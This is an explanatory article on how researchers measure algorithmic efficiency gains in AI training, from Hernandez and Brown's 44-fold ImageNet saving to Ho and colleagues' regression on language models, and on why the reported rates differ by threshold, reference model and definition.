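# Measuring algorithmic efficiency gains in AI, and whether the measured gains are too low

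## What an algorithmic efficiency gain is

Training a large AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations. The number needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen year after year, because network designs, training procedures and training data have all improved. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, or sometimes software progress, and usually express it as a yearly factor. The most familiar figure is about 3× a year, so matching last year's model takes roughly a third of the computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this figure by fitting a statistical model to data on more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023.

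Other published rates are far higher. *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year. The rate matters to the paper's subject because some proposals regulate AI by the amount of computation in a training run, and any such legal threshold has to come down as methods improve. After three years, the low end of the range is a 27-fold saving and the high end is a 216,000-fold one. Whether the true saving is larger than a reported 3× a year depends on which saving is meant, and published rates often measure different ones under the same name.

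### Compute, loss and a curve that moves left

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. (FLOP per second, which looks similar on the page, is the speed of a chip.) Nearly all current language models use a network design called the Transformer, and for the dense kind, in which every part of the network works on every piece of text, a simple rule gives the total:

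training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The factor of 6 arises because each token requires about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and about four on the way back, to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^10 × 2×10^11 = 1.2×10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

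A saving only makes sense at a fixed level of performance. For language models, the standard measure of performance is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

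Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. A fitted formula for that regularity is a scaling law, and Ho and colleagues start from one that Hoffmann and others published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error due to the model's finite size, and the third is the error due to its finite training data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from past training runs. The second and third terms shrink as powers of N and D, so each further equal cut in loss requires multiplying compute by a larger factor. Charts of AI progress therefore put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten.

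On a chart of performance against training compute, each training method gives a rising line, and a better method's line lies further to the left. If the old method reached a certain score with 10^24 FLOP and the new one reaches it with 2×10^23, the algorithmic efficiency gain is the ratio of the two, which is 5. A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP now gets a performance for which the old method would have needed 5×10^24. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the reduction in compute needed for a given performance the access effect, because more developers can afford that performance. They call the improvement in performance from a given amount of compute the performance effect. In their account, a developer that spends heavily can stay ahead even while others can match its earlier performance more cheaply.

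For a single change of method the usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C without the new technique, and record its performance.
2. Train with the same compute C and the technique, and record the better performance.
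3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring the old method up to that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In the example above, C is 10^24, C′ is 5×10^24, and the gain is 5. Ho and colleagues instead define the gain by how much an innovation reduces the compute needed for a given loss, so halving the compute is a gain of 2. The two definitions give the same number as long as the two lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens with compute and no single number describes it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a single number and lists this among its limitations.

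Most of the guesswork is also in step 3, because often nobody has trained the old method at the larger scale. In many cases, Davidson and colleagues could give only a minimum value. If an improved small model beats an unimproved large one, the gain is at least the large model's compute divided by the small model's.

### Total factors, yearly factors and halving times

Authors report the same kind of saving in several forms. Let G be the total factor over T years, g the factor per year, and h the halving time in months, meaning the time in which the compute for a fixed performance falls by half. Then:

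g = G^(1/T)

h = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

g = 2^(12/h)

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reported that the training compute needed for one image-recognition task fell 44-fold over seven years. The seventh root of 44 is 1.72, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.72 a year, halving every 15.4 months (the paper gives 16). Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for language models halved about every 8 months, which is a gain of 2^(12/8) = 2.83× a year, often rounded to 3×. The rounding hardly matters over one year, but over nine years 2.83× compounds to about 11,600× and 3× to about 19,700×.

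| Factor per year | Halving time (months) | Powers of ten per year | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.72× | 15.4 | 0.23 | 5× |
| 2.83× | 8.0 | 0.45 | 23× |
| 3× | 7.6 | 0.48 | 27× |
| 10× | 3.6 | 1.00 | 1,000× |
| 16× | 3.0 | 1.20 | 4,096× |
| 60× | 2.0 | 1.78 | 216,000× |

Percentages are a poor way to report large gains because they make different gains look nearly the same. A 44-fold saving is a 97.7% cut, and a 60-fold saving is a 98.3% cut.

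Every conversion to a yearly rate also assumes steady progress over the whole period. A single jump followed by years of no progress would give the same average as steady progress, but in that case the average would poorly predict the next year's gain.

### Effective compute

Developers have spent more on compute over time, and each unit of it has also come to achieve more. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic efficiency gain since some reference date, so it includes both changes. Hernandez and Brown explain it by imagining the methods of 2012 scaled up to match the models of 2018, with more compute, a larger network, more data and some tuning, but no cleverer ideas. The effective compute of the 2018 models is the compute this would have taken. Physical compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over that period, and Hernandez and Brown estimate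 a 25-fold efficiency gain, so effective compute grew by 300,000 × 25, or 7.5 million times. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

The factors multiply because each one acts on the output of the one before. Money buys operations at a rate set by the hardware, and operations turn into performance at a rate set by the algorithms. *GATE* gives the price of one unit of effective compute as 1/(H × S), where H is the number of operations per dollar and S is the number of effective operations per real one. Suppose that in one year a developer doubles its spending, operations per dollar grow 1.41× (the pace Pilz and colleagues cite, which is a doubling every two years), and algorithms improve by 2.83×. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.41 × 2.83, or 8. Counted in doublings, the gains can be added: one from spending, a half from hardware and one and a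 half from algorithms, for a total of three.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5× a year. This figure counts physical operations, so it already includes higher spending and better chips. Multiplying it by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency gives the growth in effective compute, so an error in that gain changes the total by the same factor. Effective compute grows 15× a year if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and 50× if it improves 10×.

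Multiplying algorithmic gains by compute growth gives totals that are hard to believe over long periods. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their rate to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, then multiply it by a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute to get a combined increase of 22 billion-fold. They say they do not directly observe a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, anywhere in their data. Nobody trained a 2014 design with 2023 compute, so the 22,000-fold figure comes from extending the fitted trend rather than from an experiment.

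### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes two meanings of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in methods that lets the most advanced models do things no model has done before. The 60× in the title refers to catch-up progress.

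Catch-up progress and frontier progress can differ widely within a single year. Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and it scores 60 on some test. Twelve months later, a rival reaches 60 with 5×10^23 FLOP, partly by training on text that the leader's model produced. Catch-up progress that year was 20×. Meanwhile, the leader uses another 10^25 FLOP and better methods to train a new model. Matching that model with the old methods would have taken 3×10^25 FLOP, so frontier progress was 3×. Both figures are correct, but using the 20× figure to predict the leader's next model would greatly overestimate its improvement.

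The rival's shortcut is called distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. An essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. By the catch-up measure, that is a gain of about 33×. But DistilBERT required BERT to exist already, and it had no ability that BERT lacked. More generally, according to the essay, a developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reach existing abilities with less compute, but not to get greater abilities from the same 10^25 FLOP.

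Scher adds a softer reason for fast catch-up. One success shows everyone else that the result is possible and often roughly how to achieve it. Progress can also be faster at the frontier. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. A catch-up measurement misses that saving because it starts when AlphaGo appears and includes only later reductions in the compute needed for AlphaGo-level play.

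Catch-up is much easier to measure than frontier progress because it needs only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Scher compares two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one came out about seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A tenfold reduction in 7.5 months is about 40× a year, though this figure comes from one pair of models. Frontier progress can't be measured as directly, because researchers have to estimate how old methods would have performed at a scale where nobody ran them. They usually do this by training a family of small models with the old method, fitting a scaling law and extrapolating to the larger scale.

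The same distinction appears in economic models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the output that AI systems deliver per unit of compute, on research tasks they can already do, from the share of tasks they can do at all. In that model, if one stops improving, no amount of improvement in the other makes up for it.

### A lower bound on what?

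Some researchers describe the usual 3× figure as conservative, a lower bound on the real rate. That claim has no meaning until they specify which quantity they are bounding, and there are at least four candidates.

The narrowest quantity is pretraining compute, the operations used in a model's first, general training on text. Ho and colleagues estimated this at fixed loss and included improvements in data. For this quantity, 3× a year is a central estimate, not a bound. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a gain of 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

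If the quantity is all training compute, it includes post-training, the later instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that shape how a model behaves. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out post-training improvements, so the case for calling 3× too low is much stronger under this definition. It still has to account for the compute that post-training uses.

The fall in total cost is less clear, because Hernandez and Brown's 44× leaves out some things that would raise it and others that would lower it. It excludes the savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier, which makes it too low as a measure of cost. It also counts only the final training run. The most efficient network in the comparison owed part of its advantage to architecture search, an automated trial of many designs, and the 44× doesn't include the computation used in that search. The figure may well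 be too high as a measure of what it took to develop that network. Dollar costs and operation counts can also fall by very different amounts. For a somewhat harder image-recognition target, the paper reports a 10-fold fall in FLOP and a 184-fold fall in dollars, from $2,323 to $12.60, though the dollar figure also reflects cheaper cloud computing and better chips.

Usefulness is the least precise of the four. Davidson and colleagues warn that a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as valuable overall as five times the compute, because more compute tends to help with everything, while many techniques help with one kind of task. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. A rate measured on those tests would then overstate the improvement in real work, and 3× could be too high.

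Agreement between published rates is weak evidence for them when they measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but two are for the compute needed to train a model and the third is for the cost of running one.

### Five choices behind every figure

Measuring an efficiency gain requires choosing a measure of performance. Loss changes smoothly and has been recorded for a long time, but few people care about it for its own sake. Test scores are closer to what users want, but they depend heavily on the test. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, further training on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to using about 5 times the compute when measured by general science and engineering tests, and more than 67 times when measured by mathematics tests.

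Measuring a gain also requires choosing a threshold, the level of performance to hold fixed. Hernandez and Brown tried two levels of image-recognition accuracy and got halving times of 16 and 17 months. In Scher's data on recent language models, however, the yearly factor ranges from about 2× at one threshold to about 30,000× at another, though the Epoch AI essay treats the highest value as an obvious outlier.

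A gain also depends on the reference model, the older model or method that serves as the starting point, and a wasteful reference makes later gains look larger. AlexNet, the 2012 network used as the reference for the 44× gain, went through its training images 90 times but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30× if training had stopped there. Choosing a reference is even harder when developers differ so much in efficiency at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differed by up to 61× in the compute they used to reach a given capability, while the improvements they all shared produced a gain of 7.5×.

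Some methods give larger efficiency gains in larger training runs, so their gain has to be stated for a specific compute budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with an imaginary algorithm that gives a 2× gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 1,000× gain at 10^25 FLOP.

The last choice is which uses of compute to count. An estimate can include only the final pretraining run, or also post-training, failed experiments, the larger model whose outputs served as training data, and running the finished model. Qwen3-30B-A3B used a tenth of its predecessor's training compute, but Scher notes that it is more expensive to use because the price per token is similar and it generates many more tokens before answering.

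## Measuring how much compute an old result now needs

The most direct way to measure an algorithmic efficiency gain is to take a result that was once the best in its field and find out how little compute it needs now. There are four steps:

1. Fix a score that an earlier model reached on some test.
2. Find later models that reach the same score, or retrain them until they do.
3. Count the FLOP that each model needed to get there.
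4. Plot the counts against release dates, and join up the models that were cheaper than everything before them.

The slope of the line joining the points is the rate of progress. Every point is an actual training run, so the method needs no scaling law and no guess about how an old design would have performed at a larger size. But it measures only catch-up progress, and only at one score.

### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

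The 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown reported comes from this procedure. Their test was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million training images, and their target was the top-5 accuracy of AlexNet. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The copy of AlexNet that they trained reached 79.1%, and this became the threshold. (The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%.)

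They trained 15 networks, AlexNet included, mostly from open-source code with its recommended settings and very little tuning. For a sixteenth, EfficientNet, they used figures that its creators sent them. All the networks learned from the same ImageNet pictures, so the result excludes any gain from better or larger datasets. For each network the count was:

training compute = 3 × FLOP per image × images per pass × passes needed to reach 79.1%

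A full training run lasted 90 passes, or epochs, through the 1.28 million training images, but the count stopped as soon as a network matched AlexNet. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image, which is multiplied by 3 to cover the forward and backward runs through the network. Its total was 90 × 1.28 million × 0.77 billion × 3, or 2.7×10^17 FLOP. EfficientNet-b0 needed about half as many operations per image and only 4 passes, for a total of 6.0×10^15 FLOP.

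When they appeared, six of the 16 networks set records for reaching the old result with the least compute. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public table of such records ("SOTA" means state of the art).

| Network | Date | Passes | Billion FLOP per image | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 2.7×10^17 | 1× |
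| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 6.1×10^16 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 2.4×10^16 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 1.3×10^16 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 1.1×10^16 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0×10^15 | 44× |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the training data, while ShuffleNet got most of its advantage from using very few operations per image. The compute needed halved about every 13 months up to GoogLeNet, about every 23 months from there to MobileNet, and about every 13 months after that. The 16-month figure is an average over all three periods. Hardware efficiency doubling every two years would have given an 11-fold saving over the same seven years.

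The other ten networks lie above the line, and two of them, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet. ResNet-50, one of the most influential designs of the decade, needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet, a smaller gain than GoogLeNet had already achieved. This was partly because ResNet-50 is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet's accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it, its efficiency at that threshold improved 2.1-fold.

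Because training stopped at the threshold, the measured efficiency depended heavily on the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's parameters. The learning rate normally falls tenfold every 30 passes, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly pass 31, just after the first drop. Hernandez and Brown therefore replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This hardly changed final accuracy, but it often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. EfficientNet also needed a shorter warm-up, the opening phase with a low learning rate. Its creators cut the warm-up from five passes to one because the final count was only four passes.

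### Translation and games

The paper applies the same method to a few other tasks, with just two models in each comparison.

| Task | Reference model | Later model | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation, higher score | GNMT | Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
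| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

Hernandez and Brown calculated the translation figures without retraining any models. Training the Seq2Seq model took an estimated 4.0×10^19 FLOP. Fully training the smaller version of the Transformer took 3.3×10^18, and its creators told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. The gain is therefore 4.0×10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3×10^18), or 61×. But the Seq2Seq entry in OpenAI's table is an ensemble, meaning several networks whose outputs are combined. Ensembles use a lot of compute to raise a score, so the baseline was inefficient and 61× is probably somewhat too high.

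The game figures deserve even less weight as yearly rates. In both cases, one research group was improving its own recent system, and Hernandez and Brown warn that such rates are in a different regime from those of a whole scientific field. The first OpenAI Five also trained for ten months while the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks, so it had to keep adapting. The retrained system learned only the final version, which must account for some of the 5× gain.

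These cases do support Hernandez and Brown's weaker claim that further efficiency gains of only 3× in Go and 5× in Dota over the following five years would be enough to overtake the image-recognition trend.

### Whether 44× is conservative

Hernandez and Brown think their measured gain is too low, mainly because measuring the compute needed to match AlexNet leaves out the advance AlexNet itself made. They suggest that new abilities of this kind might represent an efficiency gain of 100× or more. In a podcast interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez agreed that the result was "more like a floor". He also said the AI researchers he talked to had expected something nearer 10×.

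Two of their other reasons for thinking the measured gain is too low concern the AlexNet target. Designers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, and 79.1% was the final accuracy only for AlexNet. Tuning the later networks to reach that level quickly could only have reduced the compute they needed. The copy of AlexNet they used also started from better initial parameter values than the 2012 original, so the reference was already slightly modernised.

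The 44× estimate may instead be too high. Cutting AlexNet's surplus training passes lowers the gain to 30×. AlexNet was also trained with the old stepwise learning rate, while the models it was compared with used a smoother one. So 44× is not a strict lower bound, even for the narrow quantity it measures.

The choice of tasks may matter more, because all of them had attracted heavy investment and visible progress. Hernandez and Brown cite Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in six areas of computing. Grace recommends treating the review's estimates as optimistic, partly because progress is likely to be faster on problems that have good measures. The same reasoning applies to ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown say it is an open question whether the techniques behind the 44× gain would help as much on other tasks, such as certain reasoning tasks.

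The count leaves out the tuning runs and failed designs behind each network, and it is hard to say whether this makes the measured gain too high or too low. Leaving out the compute used for architecture search makes EfficientNet look more efficient. But some improvements make networks train reliably over a wider range of settings, so developers waste fewer runs, and the 44× figure doesn't include that reduction.

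FLOP can also be a poor guide to the time a network takes on real chips. A well-known example is EfficientNet, the end point of the 44× line. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) compared networks on one Nvidia chip. EfficientNet-B0 processed images slightly more slowly than ResNet-50, although it needed less than a tenth of the operations. If training speeds on that chip had the same ratio, EfficientNet's 20-fold advantage over ResNet-50 at the AlexNet threshold would shrink to about 2-fold in chip time. Larger versions of EfficientNet are also slow for their FLOP. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), a network with 1.8 times the FLOP of EfficientNet-B6 ran 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips, and *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) describes a network that was five times faster than EfficientNet-B5 and made fewer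 errors. The main cause is that these chips often spend their time moving data to and from memory instead of calculating.

### How the threshold changes the answer

The curves of accuracy against compute for an old method and a better one are rarely parallel, so the measured gain depends on the accuracy level at which they are compared. Suppose a method from 2012 has an accuracy ceiling of 80% and one from 2016 has a ceiling of 90%. For both, every tenfold increase in compute halves the gap to the ceiling. The old method needs 10^17 FLOP to reach 60% accuracy, and the new one needs half as much.

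| Accuracy held fixed | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10^17 | 5×10^16 | 2× | 48 months |
| 75% | 10^19 | 5×10^17 | 20× | 11 months |
| 79% | 2.1×10^21 | 1.4×10^18 | 1,500× | 4.5 months |
| 82.5% | never | 5×10^18 | no finite value | – |

Comparing the same two methods, a researcher finds slow progress at 60% and fast progress at 75%. The chosen level also changes how much credit goes to compute and how much to the new method. If budgets grew from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP over those four years, more compute alone would have raised the old method from 60% to 75%. The old method could not have reached 82.5% on any budget, so the new method gets all the credit at that level.

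Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) raised this objection to the 44× figure in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. To show how much it matters, they estimated halving times for ImageNet at several thresholds of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's single best guess. AlexNet scores about 63% on this stricter measure. The last column converts their halving times to yearly factors.

| Top-1 accuracy held fixed | Halving time (months) | Factor per year |
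|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The halving time changes about elevenfold from the top row to the bottom, which is the basis for saying that the choice of threshold can change the estimate by a factor of ten. The change in the yearly factor is enormous, but nearly all of it comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the yearly factor stays within 2.9× to 4.7×. The best models trained without extra data scored around 87% at the time, so 88% was at the edge of what anybody had achieved. The threshold matters most near the limit of current ability, and a figure measured there means very little.

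Hernandez and Brown found a similar halving time at a second threshold, the accuracy of ResNet-50, but an inconsistency in the data weakens that check. OpenAI's table of records lists 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for the EfficientNet that matched it. The ratio is about 23, yet the table gives a reduction factor of 10, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

### A rate without a threshold

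Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate avoids choosing a threshold. They collected results for about a hundred published image-recognition models and fitted one formula to all of them:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(compute)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute. Each year of progress adds b to C, and so does multiplying compute by e^(b/c). The halving time is therefore ln 2 × c/b years. The fitted values, 0.159 for b and 0.154 for c, give about 8 months. Refitting the formula many times on resampled data gave an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with an interval from 1.4 to 10. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is within the 95% interval, as Epoch AI notes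 in its summary of the paper, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Erdil and Besiroglu still expect the true halving time to be shorter than 16 months, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because their table shows a halving time below 8 months at roughly AlexNet's level. They also argue that retrained old networks benefit from modern software libraries, which hides some of the progress. But faster libraries mostly shorten training without changing the number of operations, so it isn't obvious why they would affect a count of FLOP. The choice of models may explain more. Erdil and Besiroglu used results as originally published and excluded all re-implementations and networks designed by automated search, which excluded most of Hernandez and Brown's data.

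Using a single formula avoids the choice of threshold but requires assumptions. One is a constant rate of progress, which Erdil and Besiroglu adopted because they had too little data to detect changes in the rate. Another is that perfect accuracy is possible with unlimited compute and data. In an online discussion of the paper, *revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of its authors estimates that 1–2% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, though he thinks this matters little for describing the past decade. He worries more that researchers have adapted their methods to ImageNet's peculiarities, which raises the score without extra compute and so counts as algorithmic progress even when it doesn't help with other images. He advises against using point estimates as high as one doubling a year to forecast progress towards general AI.

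### When the old method never reaches the score

The empty cell in the invented example also occurs with real models. VGG-11 needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach 79.1% accuracy, so it was less efficient by the fixed-threshold method. But VGG-11 went on to reach about 87%, while AlexNet, as trained, levelled off at 79.1%. VGG-11's advantage at 85% is therefore unlimited, because that AlexNet never reaches 85%.

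Whether an old method has a ceiling depends on what one allows it to scale. A network of fixed size with fixed data soon stops improving. A larger network with more data might go much further, but then somebody has to pay for the larger run or extrapolate to it. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a rough idea of how this works. With their fitted constants, a method from 2012 that learns only from ImageNet's own 1.28 million images levels off at about 86% top-1 accuracy, no matter how much compute it gets. The gain at 88% is then infinite, unless the old method also gets more pictures. (They caution against applying the formula far outside the range of their data.)

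This is a problem for anyone who calls a fixed-threshold figure a lower bound. In the invented example, "at least 2×" is correct for every accuracy from 60% upwards. But the gain grows without limit as the threshold rises, so the bound doesn't show whether the typical gain is 3× or 3,000×. Saying that the true figure is higher is also trivial, because a harder threshold always gives a higher one. The claim is informative only for a stated score or range of scores. It also needs a stated reference model, since progress can look unbounded against one method and absent against another, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out.

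Part of the confusion comes from making two different comparisons. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) separates the compute that new methods save in reaching an old score from the extra compute that old methods would need to reach a new one. Hernandez and Brown measured the first quantity, which is always finite. Their argument that 44× is too low relies on the second, which few people have tested and which may be infinite. A high estimate of the extra compute old methods would need doesn't show that the measured saving was wrong.

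### Checking a fixed-threshold figure

Six questions cover most of what can go wrong with a figure of this kind.

1. How hard is the score? An easy one usually gives a low gain. One near the old method's ceiling gives a huge gain that will change with the next small shift in the threshold. The safest figures come with results at several levels, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which repeats its estimate across the whole range of ability in its data.
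2. Did anybody train the old method to that score? If not, the figure includes an extrapolation.
3. Was the reference run wasteful? Passes after the accuracy had stopped rising, or an ensemble where one network would do, make the gain too high.
4. Did the newer models get special treatment? Tuning them to hit the target quickly raises the gain, and leaving them tuned for something else lowers it. On ImageNet, the learning-rate schedule alone was often worth a factor of 2 to 4.
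5. Did every model learn from the same data? If so, the figure leaves out improvements in data. If not, it may include them, along with anything the newer model learned from the outputs of a larger one.
6. How many models define the line, and over how long? Two systems from one laboratory a few months apart can't support a yearly rate for the whole field.

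## Estimating the rate from hundreds of published language models

A fixed-threshold comparison can use only models that reach the same score, which excludes most published models. The alternative is to fit one formula to all the models' results and calculate the rate of progress from the fitted constants. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image recognition, and Ho and colleagues did it for language models. The usual figure of 3× a year comes from Ho and colleagues' result.

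### The models and their scores

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The models' scores date from 2012 to 2023 and come from three standard collections of text. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test text. Penn Treebank is an older collection with a much smaller vocabulary.

Papers usually report the result as perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 20, which corresponds to a loss of 3.0, means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

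The analysis needs each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training set size. About 231 models had all four. Of these, 103 were Transformers and most of the others were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and whose best-known example is the LSTM. To stop a few papers from dominating the result, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models from each, which removed about 50 more models.

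They also left out models they expected to scale differently, including distilled models, models compressed after training, models designed by automated search, and models that look up text in a database while answering. The 3× figure therefore excludes gains from distillation, which makes catch-up progress so fast, as well as gains from post-training.

About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs now use more than 10^26, so applying the estimated rate to them means extrapolating by at least four powers of ten.

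### A scaling law with the date in it

The formula starts from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Ho and colleagues replace the number of parameters and the number of training tokens with effective versions, which grow exponentially with the date even when the real numbers stay the same:

effective N = N × e^(n·t)

effective D = D × e^(d·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. Substituting these into the scaling law gives:

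L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b·t)

where a = α·n and b = β·d. The regression estimates a, b, α and β, so n is a/α and d is b/β.

The halving time follows from asking how much smaller a later model can be. After t years, a developer can use e^(n·t) times fewer parameters and e^(d·t) times fewer tokens and still reach the same loss. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so it falls by the product of the two factors. With g as the efficiency gain per year:

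ln g = a/α + b/β

The halving time in months is then 12 × ln 2 / ln g, as before.

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, gives a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. Parameters contribute 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 to ln g, and data contribute 0.036/0.040 = 0.90. The total is 0.96, which means a gain of 2.6× a year and a halving time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula 100 times on resampled data and report a median halving time of 8.4 months.

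This calculation divides one small number by another, so small changes in the fit can change the estimated gain a lot. If β were 0.030 instead of 0.040, the same b would give a gain of 3.5× a year. The 95% interval for β runs from 0.023 to 0.062, and the one for b runs from slightly below zero to 0.080.

The fit also separates the two kinds of progress poorly. In the resampled fits, a high value of a usually comes with a low value of b, and neither differs from zero at the usual level of statistical significance. Their combined effect varies much less, so the overall gain in compute is easier to estimate than its parts. Nearly all of the measured progress appears as better use of data. But in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, calls this pretty weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters.

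### Choosing among 90 formulas

Because nobody knows the right formula in advance, Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large constants, for 90 combinations. Some versions allowed progress only in parameters or only in data. Others had a separate rate for each test, or let the exponents α and β change over time.

They compared the versions of the formula by leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one model from the data, fits the formula to the rest, predicts the removed model's loss, and repeats this for every model. A formula that fits well only because it has many constants will predict the removed models badly. The table gives the average squared error in the first version of the paper, with each formula at its best penalty. Ho and colleagues included the formulas in the last two rows only for comparison.

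| Formula | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Separate rates of progress for each test | 0.0485 |
| One rate for all tests (the preferred formula) | 0.0486 |
| Progress only in the use of data | 0.0487 |
| Equal progress on both error terms | 0.0490 |
| Progress only in the use of parameters | 0.0493 |
| Progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 |
| No progress over time | 0.0631 |
| Total training compute in place of N and D | 0.7205 |

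The formula that assumes no progress predicts clearly worse than the top five, so the publication date provides information that model size and data don't. But the top five predict almost equally well, even though they imply different things about where the progress happened. Ho and colleagues chose the second because it gives a single rate and needs fewer constants than the first.

The fitted model predicts well overall, with an R² of about 0.91 on held-out language models, but its individual predictions are rough. Its mean squared error of 0.0486 corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 in loss, or about 25% in perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimate that one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by only about 10%. Estimating the rate therefore requires many language models released over many years, and the method provides little information about progress in a particular year.

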